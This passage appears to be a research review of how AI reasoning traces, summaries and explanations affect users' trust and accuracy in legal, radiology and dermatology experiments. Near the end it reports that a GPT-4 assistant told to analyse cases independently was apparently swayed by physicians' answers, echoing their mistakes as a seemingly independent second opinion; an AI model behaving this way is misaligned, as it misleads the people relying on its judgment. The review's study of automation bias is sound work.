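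Interviews from *ReTrace* fit the idea that people treat understanding the model as a reason to feel sure. One participant said confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result", though some others reported more doubt after seeing the model repeatedly check itself. The questions were easy to verify, and accuracy hardly varied. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with a raw trace, 16 with one visualisation and 17 with the other.

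### How people used the reasoning

Participants also described in writing how they had used the chatbot, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into groups. Among those who saw the full trace, 35% mainly used the chatbot as a source of answers. One wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% used the trace to guide them through the problem, and 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. About 10% found the trace a burden. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to "dumb it down" and shorten its reasoning.

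Of the participants shown the summary, 39% used it as an aid to their reasoning, 29% compared it with an answer of their own, and 28% mainly took the model's answers. One participant who compared answers described checking the model's reasoning whenever they disagreed with it, and keeping their own answer if the reasoning didn't persuade them. Ideally, a clinician or lawyer would use a trace this way, but fewer than a third of participants reported doing so with either display. The share was 8 points higher in the summary group, though with groups of this size the difference could be chance.

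Such self-descriptions may be too favorable. Participants also completed a questionnaire about how carefully they plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when they work with AI. Those who rated themselves as more careful overestimated their scores slightly more (correlation 0.18). In the 2024 study, people who knew more about AI were likewise more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. A hospital or law firm should therefore be wary of relying on staff's assurances that they check what an assistant tells them.

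### More trust from a summary, but no better answers

The comparison between the summary and the bare answer is much cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. It is also the most relevant comparison for commercial assistants, which commonly show summaries. On average, people with a summary got 0.07 fewer questions right than people with only the answer. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 fewer to 0.2 more, so if summaries help at all with questions like these, they add at most about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

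Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, a modest but statistically significant increase. People also reported less frustration when they saw a summary (29 out of 100, compared with 38 for a bare answer), but they were no more likely to end up with the right answer.

The extra trust did not lower scores here, and overestimation was not significantly higher than with a bare answer. Trust may matter more outside the experiment, because LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them and participants never had to decide whether to look something up. A person without a lawyer who asks about a time limit does, and if a summary makes her trust the answer more, she may not open the judgment that the assistant cites. Fernandes and colleagues did not measure whether people check less, and most of their participants had no legal training. Only 39 had ever taken the LSAT,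 and they scored slightly lower than the rest. A lawyer would know the law and where to verify it, but LSAT questions don't test either.

Even in this comparison, the groups differed in more than the summary. After every problem, people who saw reasoning also rated how useful it was, whether it matched the answer and how confident they were in the model. Giving these ratings ten times may have affected how they felt about the chatbot, and it probably accounts for some of the extra 16 minutes they took. The experiment also showed the summary to everyone in that group, whereas ChatGPT usually places it in a menu that users can leave closed.

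### Length, layout and expressed doubt

Changing the length of the text does not seem to solve the problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each question had long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare statements of how sure the model was. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, but the result may well still apply because it concerns how people respond to length.

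Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found signs that people catch wrong answers most often in medium-length responses. They asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to critical thinking questions, including some answers with a wrong conclusion planted after sound reasoning. They estimated that people correctly rejected a wrong answer 54% of the time when the response was medium-length, compared with 25% for short responses and 31% for long ones. However, only seven responses were wrong, so each figure is based on a few questions, and the errors in the medium-length responses may have been easier to spot. The longest response was 150 words, which is short even for a trace summary.

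Layout can mislead people about how well they are checking. In an error-finding experiment by Lim and colleagues, participants most often chose a format that split the problem into smaller questions as the best for critical evaluation. They found 90.5% of the planted errors with it, but they also wrongly flagged 20.8% of the sound solutions, the highest false-alarm rate of the six formats.

How much certainty the text expresses may matter more than its length or layout. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. The equivalent figure for readers of the ordinary explanations was only 59% to 60%, because the explanations conveyed little of the models' uncertainty. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence,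 such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

They did not get better at answering the questions themselves, because most did not know enough to replace an answer they doubted. A patient who reads that the assistant is unsure about simvastatin also lacks that knowledge, but she can ask a pharmacist.

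## Radiologists given step-by-step explanations

Radiologists are a good test of whether written reasoning helps people who are able to check it, because they can look at the scan again if they doubt an assistant's answer. The strongest evidence for showing users the reasoning also comes from them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients, each from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a series of multiple-choice image puzzles in the New England Journal of Medicine, but the radiologists had to type in their own answers.

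One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an ordinary language model, in one of three formats. Spitzer and colleagues did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. The first format gave a single diagnosis in about 63 words, with little or no reasoning. The second was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The third was a step-by-step explanation of about 190 words that ended in a single diagnosis.

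| | No AI | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | – | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | – | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | – | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Right diagnoses followed | – | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | – | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

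(The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was itself correct. For the ranked list, GPT-4's score and the last two rows count only the first diagnosis.)

Only the step-by-step explanation clearly improved on working without AI. It beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that radiologists could compare the model's reasoning with what they knew, and so follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

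The results for the ranked list fit that account. Radiologists who saw a list mostly accepted its first entry, even in the seven cases where it was wrong. In three of those cases, the correct diagnosis was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why radiologists passed over a correct diagnosis that was on the list. The list also gave only reasons in favor of each diagnosis. Palod and colleagues tested explanations that gave reasons for and against, and lay readers accepted fewer wrong answers with them.

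### Where the gain came from

Adding a step-by-step explanation to the diagnosis does not seem to have helped radiologists reject wrong answers. They followed 28% of wrong diagnoses when shown only the diagnosis and 30% when also shown the explanation. The paper gives only percentages, but the counts that fit them are 34 out of 120 and 28 out of 92. With samples of this size, the true difference could easily be 10 points in either direction.

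By the same method, radiologists followed 320 of 360 right diagnoses (89%) when they saw the bare diagnosis and 340 of 368 (92%) when they saw the step-by-step explanation. These make up 66.7% of all answers in the first group and 73.9% in the second, and the 7.2-point difference accounts for the step-by-step group's whole lead. About 4.4 of those points come from the extra case that GPT-4 got right, and 2.8 from radiologists agreeing with right diagnoses more often. Overruling the model accounted for about the same share of correct answers in both groups.

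The extra case matters because prompting a model to reason step by step can make it more accurate, whether or not anyone reads the steps. A hospital choosing between these two prompts would want both benefits and wouldn't need to separate them. But a developer deciding whether to display reasoning could have GPT-4 write the steps, hide them, and show only the resulting diagnosis. The experiment had no group that saw this, which would be needed to isolate the effect of displaying the steps.

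Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in other ways. They first kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either correct in every format or incorrect in every format. Judging by the percentages, that left eight cases. Radiologists diagnosed 77.6% of them correctly without AI, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with the step-by-step explanation and 95.8% with the ranked list. The step-by-step explanation no longer had a significant effect. They reply, fairly, that this restriction excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. With scores this high, GPT-4 also almost certainly got all eight cases right, so the comparison can't show how radiologists handle its errors.

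Their better reply is a regression on all the cases, which adjusts for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, radiologists' odds of answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step explanation as with the bare diagnosis (p = 0.016), and 2.8 times as high as with the ranked list. This is evidence that the format had an effect. But the adjustment barely distinguishes one wrong diagnosis from another, and GPT-4 made only four to seven mistakes per format. If its mistakes were easier to spot in one format, that would show up in the regression as an effect of the format.

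Other adjustments gave mixed results. Adjusting for differences between the radiologists, such as experience and IT skills, increased the step-by-step group's lead over no AI to 15.1 points, but its lead over the bare diagnosis was then significant only at the looser 10% level. Adjusting for the time the radiologists took and the length of the texts cut the lead over the bare diagnosis to 2.5 points. That adjustment probably goes too far, because extra length is part of what distinguishes an explanation from a bare answer.

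Radiologists also showed little sign of checking the individual steps. They followed right diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time when it contained an error. Following a right diagnosis despite an error may be harmless, because a radiologist who can see the disease on the scan has no reason to reject the diagnosis over a faulty sentence. But when the diagnosis in this format was wrong, the explanation always contained an error too, and radiologists still gave the wrong diagnosis 30% of the time.

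Some of these radiologists would have given the wrong answer without any advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) estimates how often this happens among family doctors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant displayed possible diagnoses and brief reasons. In the others, it ran without the doctors seeing its output. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the 38.8% is how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant on their own. The 30% that Spitzer and colleagues report therefore overstates how many radiologists the advice misled,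 with either format.

GPT-4 alone scored higher than every group of radiologists, so radiologists could raise their scores just by agreeing with it more often, as in the first half of Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment. The same display might not help in a clinic where the assistant was worse than the radiologist.

The text in this experiment was also much easier to read than a full trace, because it was only 190 words long and led directly to a diagnosis. The closest equivalent in a current assistant is a trace summary. The result therefore supports giving radiologists a short argument they can compare with the scan, but it is weak evidence for giving them pages of unedited text.

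### Heatmaps and suggested grades

Earlier studies of explanations for clinicians were discouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. An image model gave its own estimates, and half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

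The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap revealed this bias by highlighting bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | No heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

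The heatmap recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A small protective effect is possible, but most of the harm remained. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who sees a bright patch on a collarbone has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and then that age alone is a bad ground for diagnosing pneumonia. The sentence "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would have been far easier to reject.

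Heatmaps add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to only 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap.

The mammogram readers in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, were misled much more easily than the radiologists in the 2026 experiment. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy dropped steeply at every level of experience. One reason may be that the suggestions were categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading mammograms. Grades differ by degree more than named diseases do, so a reader can more easily accept a wrong category when it is next to the right one.

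Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that this study included no readings without AI. The drop therefore combines the help from a right suggestion with the harm from a wrong one, and we can't tell how large each was. Human advice can cause the same problem. In *Do as AI say* (2021), human experts wrote all the advice on a set of chest X-rays, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

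### Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

Experiments that rely on a model's natural mistakes have only a handful of errors to study, so some recent trials have planted errors instead. The most informative is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

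Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half the cases contained planted errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

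All of these physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped. The trial does show that trained physicians who are free to ignore a chatbot can still become much less accurate because of it. It did not vary how much reasoning the physicians saw, so we don't know whether a longer explanation would have made the planted errors easier to spot or more convincing.

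A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different kind of display. Seventy-two trained physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw a note on ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (1.4 to 13.9).

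Dratsch had proposed something similar after the mammography study, telling the Radiological Society of North America that systems could show the probability of each output. The traffic light has one advantage over an explanation because it doesn't come from the model that made the mistake. But the researchers had deliberately written these mistakes into the recommendations, so other models had a good chance of giving a different answer. When a model makes a mistake on its own, others may well make the same one, and the light would be green despite the mistake.

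Two further studies are evidence against relying on the explanation itself. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians. Biased outputs greatly reduced that benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a significant number of errors.

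### What an expert can check

There is still good reason to think experts could gain more from reasoning than lay readers do. One of the easier cases in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment was hepatic echinococcosis, a tapeworm infection that forms cysts in the liver. Suppose a radiologist reads in an explanation that a large cyst on the scan contains several smaller ones, which is typical of the infection. She can look for the smaller cysts and knows what else might look similar, so she can test each step. The people who judged physics answers for Palod and colleagues had nothing comparable to check and could go only by how the text read.

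This would also explain why the gain came from cases where the AI's diagnosis was right. A radiologist may reject a correct diagnosis she is unsure about if it comes without an explanation. If an explanation points to something she missed and can now see, she has a good reason to change her mind. This helps her even if the explanation doesn't make her better at catching mistakes. Specialists seem to benefit too. On cases from their own subspecialty, they gained 13.0 points with step-by-step explanations and 7.9 points with a bare diagnosis, compared with using no AI.

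*Augmentation or erosion?* similarly argues that AI assistance in general helps when clinicians can check it with little effort. When software marks a suspicious spot during a colonoscopy, the doctor only has to look at the spot. But checking a written diagnosis of a complicated patient takes much the same thinking as making the diagnosis. The review offers this as a possible reason why, in a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 barely changed their diagnostic reasoning scores (76% with it and 74% without), even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A step-by-step explanation could make checking easier by breaking one large question into several small ones, but only if the reader can see the answers to the small ones or already knows them.

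Brain scan results show how much a reader's experience matters when an error is easy to locate. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The study was small, with three readers at each experience level, but we would expect this pattern if experts look at the marked spot and recognise that it is harmless.

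Medical students have much less expertise than radiologists. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly gave 111 of them correct explanations, misleading ones or none. According to EndoAI (2026), the misleading explanations often went from true premises to a false conclusion. They significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while the correct ones brought no significant improvement. But the students had not yet started their main clinical rotations, and without an explanation they got only 21% of the questions right, which is close to guessing. Someone who knows that little can't use a good explanation or guard against a bad one. Lay people may be slightly better off. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University, describes an experiment on skin diagnosis in which explanations helped them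 when the AI was right but hurt them more when it was wrong.

Expertise also has limits when doctors check documents instead of images. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 dermatology physicians answered written questions, then saw an assistant's answers with sources and could revise their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the assistant helped overall. But they resisted wrong advice far less often when they thought a source supported it.

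These physicians opened the source and decided whether it supported the answer, as a careful reader should. Their instructions were to judge this separately from whether the answer was correct. Still, the difference doesn't prove that the sources misled them, because the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. A physician already partly persuaded by the answer may have read the source more generously.

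## Skin diagnosis by the public and by primary care doctors

In a large experiment on skin diagnosis, written explanations made lay people more accurate on average, but also more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Primary care doctors, unlike the radiologists, gained no clear benefit from them. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same four kinds of display on both groups. Nature Medicine published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI. The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate an assistant must be for its explanations to do more good than harm.

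The 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Beforehand, they read a guide to the usual warning signs, such as an asymmetrical shape or an irregular border. An image model labelled every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that each participant saw ten right labels and two wrong ones, an accuracy of 83.3%. One group saw only the label and the model's confidence in it. The other groups saw the label with a heatmap, three similar photographs that had the same label, or a short bulleted explanation.

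GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote the bullet points after the image model had chosen the label. The prompt included the label, asked for the reason behind it, and instructed GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt may have made the explanations sound confident. Because the explanations were written after the fact, readers saw none of the doubt that a full reasoning trace might have contained.

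The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's label. Some first judged each photograph without the AI's help, then saw the label and could change their answer. The rest saw the label from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the label hidden.

### Gains and losses for lay people

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The written explanation raised accuracy most when the AI's label was right and lowered it most when the label was wrong.

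| Change in lay accuracy (points) | Bare prediction | Heatmap | Similar photographs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) repeats the published version's figures for the gain and loss from the written explanation and the loss from the bare prediction.

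Because there were only two possible answers, each point of accuracy lost on wrong labels is a point of added acceptance. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised acceptance of right labels by 4.8 points and of wrong labels by 6.5, so people followed the AI more without becoming more selective. Together, these changes widened the gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong labels by 11.3 points, a statistically significant effect (95% interval 1.0 to 21.6), though neither change was significant on its own.

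In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi points out that a wrong model hurt performance more than a right one helped. This is partly because unaided people already agreed with most of the right labels, so few of those answers were left to change. If people were about 70% accurate before they saw the AI's label, both on photographs it got right and on those it got wrong, then about 45% of those who disagreed with a right label switched to it after seeing the written explanation (13.4 out of 30), compared with 30% of those who disagreed with a wrong one (21.1 out of 70). On that assumption, people resisted wrong labels somewhat more. But the photographs that the AI got wrong were probably harder for people too, which would bring the two shares closer together.

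The quality of the explanation seems to have mattered little. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, though they agreed only moderately. When the label was right but the explanation was poor, people still improved by about 9 points more with poor text than with poor similar photographs, and about 11 points more than with a poor heatmap. This did no harm, because the label was right, but it suggests that people were not checking the bullet points against the photograph.

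Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely made up a clinical sign in its explanations, but often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the image model labelled an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma. The explanation said that one half did not match the other, which was a fair description of the mole. A dermatologist would know that such moles can be harmless, but a lay reader who has just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign would take the mismatch as confirmation of melanoma.

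When lay people read an explanation of a wrong label, their confidence also became a worse guide to their accuracy, so they were less likely to notice which of their answers needed a second opinion.

### How accurate the AI has to be

If $p$ is the share of labels that are right, the written explanation changes accuracy, compared with the bare prediction, by

$$4.8p - 6.5(1-p)$$

percentage points. At the experiment's 83.3%, this comes to about 2.9 points. Per 1,000 judgments, the explanation adds 40 right answers where the AI is right and 11 errors where it is wrong. It therefore does net harm if an added error costs more than about 3.7 times what an added right answer is worth. The same calculation for other levels of AI accuracy gives:

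| AI accuracy | Net effect of the explanation | Cost ratio at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 57.5% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| 70% | +1.4 points | 1.7 |
| 83.3% | +2.9 points | 3.7 |
| 95% | +4.2 points | 14 |

The break-even accuracy is about 58%, so by this measure almost any assistant worth using should explain its answers to lay people. Good current assistants would probably fall near the bottom of the table on common questions and higher up on rare ones.

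These are rough estimates. The 2.9-point advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.10), with an interval from about −0.6 to 6.4. The table also keeps acceptance rates fixed, although they would probably rise with the AI's accuracy. Xu and colleagues collected the lay data in spring 2024, and a current model would probably write better explanations of right labels and more convincing ones of wrong labels.

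### What a missed melanoma does to the calculation

Counting right answers gives every mistake the same weight, but mistaking a melanoma for a mole may delay cancer treatment, while the opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary appointment.

In the worst case, every added error would be a missed melanoma and every added right answer would be a harmless mole correctly identified. Per 1,000 judgments, the explanation would then spare 40 people a needless appointment but lead to 11 more missed melanomas. A missed melanoma is surely more than 3.7 times as bad as a needless appointment, so in that case the assistant should not show the explanation.

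The real balance is probably better than that, since an explanation can also persuade someone to take a melanoma seriously. Across all four displays, AI help raised accuracy by 11.1 points on moles but only 0.5 on melanomas (interval −1.2 to 2.3). If the written explanation followed the same pattern, it would have reduced false alarms and left about as many melanomas missed. It would then be better than the prediction alone, but of little use for finding cancer.

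Xu and colleagues do not give the results for moles and melanomas separately for each display, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth. If a missed melanoma is 100 times as bad as a needless appointment, one extra missed melanoma per 1,000 judgments outweighs the 40 added right answers. This experiment was far too small to detect a change of that size. Also, half of its photographs showed melanomas, whereas most spots people worry about are harmless.

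A developer could explain only the alarming labels. A mistaken explanation would then send someone to a doctor who could correct it, and the assistant would never give users reasons to think a cancer was harmless. But this would lose much of the benefit, because lay people improved mainly at recognising moles. The restriction is still reasonable for a melanoma checker. US rules would generally treat such a product as a medical device because it analyses images and advises patients.

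Patients need to know what to do about a skin condition as well as what it is called. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports on a randomised study in which lay people named skin conditions correctly 22.8% of the time with an AI tool, 7.9% with their usual methods, and 36.2% when a panel of dermatologists supplied the answers. The AI tool also made people more confident, but it did not improve their understanding of what to do next, which matters more than the name when the condition could be melanoma.

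### Doctors who started at 11.5%

The 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task. They saw only a photograph, with no patient history, and typed in up to three diagnoses. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare skin lymphoma. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and at least one of their diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time.

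AI help raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis by 21.5 points. The gain was largest with the bare prediction (25.8 points), followed by the heatmap (21.6), similar photographs (21.0) and the written explanation (17.7). This order is roughly the reverse of the lay results. On average, clinicians performed best with only a prediction, as Zewe reports, but the 8.1-point gap between the bare prediction and the written explanation could easily be due to chance (interval −4.4 to 20.7).

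Wrong labels barely changed the doctors' accuracy with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the doctors resilient to the AI's errors. The figures support this only weakly, because the doctors were right just 11.5% of the time on those photographs to begin with. Even if they had copied every wrong label, their accuracy would have fallen by about 11.5 points at most, whereas lay people's could have fallen several times as much. By a rough count, the doctors who judged first gave only 20 to 30 right answers that a wrong label could have changed, or five to seven per display.

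Accuracy also can't show whether a doctor has swapped one wrong diagnosis for another. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, and the doctor first writes eczema, then changes it to psoriasis because the AI suggested it. She has followed bad advice, but both answers score zero. To measure this, the researchers would have to count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, as in the radiology experiment.

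The doctors were slow to follow good advice. With AI help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right about 80% of the time. At least one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time, so they often added the AI's suggestion to the list without putting it first. That might be sensible in a real clinic, since a second possibility can prompt a test or a referral. But it means some of the apparent resilience may be a general reluctance to change a first diagnosis, whether or not the AI is right.

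The written explanation may have helped doctors judge when they were likely to be right. Without AI, doctors' confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (correlation 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. That would be valuable in primary care, where an unsure doctor can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

However, a correlation does not show that the doctors were well calibrated. If every doctor were 30 points too confident, the most accurate ones could still be the most confident. Doctors' average confidence rose by 3.5 points with the written explanation, but the paper does not report whether this brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. The statistics imply that the correlation of 0.49 comes from about 26 doctors, so another sample might give a noticeably different figure.

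### Students, family doctors and dermatologists

The lay people and doctors did different tasks, so comparing them reveals little about expertise. For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. Adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (2.2 to 12.4).

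This definition confuses deference with lack of knowledge. A doctor who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of missing both of two photographs that the AI got wrong, and so would usually count as deferential. Someone who knows more is less likely to miss both, however much attention she pays to the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate without AI (65.8%, against 72.5% for the rest). Weaker participants may well defer more, but they would also be labeled deferential more often than the rest even if nobody deferred.

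Xu suggests that clinicians check the explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form an opinion. This is plausible, but it describes specialists better than the primary care doctors, few of whom can have had the right diagnosis in mind. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their accuracy, averaged over cancerous and harmless cases, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The average gain was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

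These results suggest that an explanation helps most when the reader knows enough about the particular problem to check it, which a medical degree does not guarantee. A family doctor looking at a photograph of a rare lymphoma may be closer in knowledge to a lay reader than to a dermatologist, so an assistant that decided what to show based on the user's job title would sometimes choose badly.

### Asking readers to judge first

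Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. When the AI's diagnosis came first, the share of lay people who deferred to it was 8.4 percentage points higher on average than when they diagnosed first. Among doctors given explanations written by a language model, the share was 19.0 points higher, the largest increase for any display. The likely cause is anchoring. A doctor who reads a well-written argument for eczema before looking closely at a rash may then see it as eczema.

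This evidence for a judgment-first design is less clear than the paper claims. Each group had roughly 20 doctors, so the 19-point increase amounts to about four people. After adjustment for differences between the participants, the increase was 12.1 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The result also relies on the flawed definition of deference. Final accuracy was almost the same in either order. It differed by 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for doctors, and neither difference was significant.

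The table of gains and losses measures changes from an unaided answer, so it presumably covers only participants who judged first. If so, the 21.1-point loss among lay people happened even though they had already committed to an answer.

Better evidence for judging before seeing the AI's advice comes from outside medicine. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, had trainee teachers choose a response to classroom situations and a reason for it. Six of the 12 AI recommendations were right and six contained a plausible mistake. One mistake was to infer that a quiet pupil was not engaged, although the description mentioned her careful notes and finished work. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of answering correctly and 60% lower odds of copying both the AI's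 response and its reason.

When the advice was right, trainees who judged first had 0.82 times the odds of a correct answer. This difference was not statistically significant, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so a real loss is quite possible. If half of the answers would be correct without judging first, whether the AI was right or wrong, then judging first would raise accuracy by 15.7 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lower it by 4.9 points when the AI was right. It would therefore lower overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. Judging first could still be worthwhile in medicine, where accepting a wrong answer often does more harm than rejecting a right one.

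The loss occurs because people who have already formed a view are harder to sway in either direction. *First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect with AI summaries of customer reviews. The summaries influenced people most when they came before the reviews, and often didn't change people's opinions at all when they had already read the reviews.

A trial found no overall benefit from having doctors assess a case before seeing an AI's analysis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Some consulted it from the start. Others wrote their own assessment first, then received the AI's analysis with a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who started with the AI averaged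 85% and those who wrote their own assessment first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

Both groups did better than physicians without AI, who scored 75%. But the AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so physicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. The trial had no planted errors, which judging first is supposed to protect against. It therefore doesn't contradict Yan's result, but it shows that judging first may keep physicians from benefiting fully when the AI is good.

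The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis. A physician who had made a mistake could then receive what looked like an independent second opinion agreeing with it. Developers can avoid this by having the model write its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

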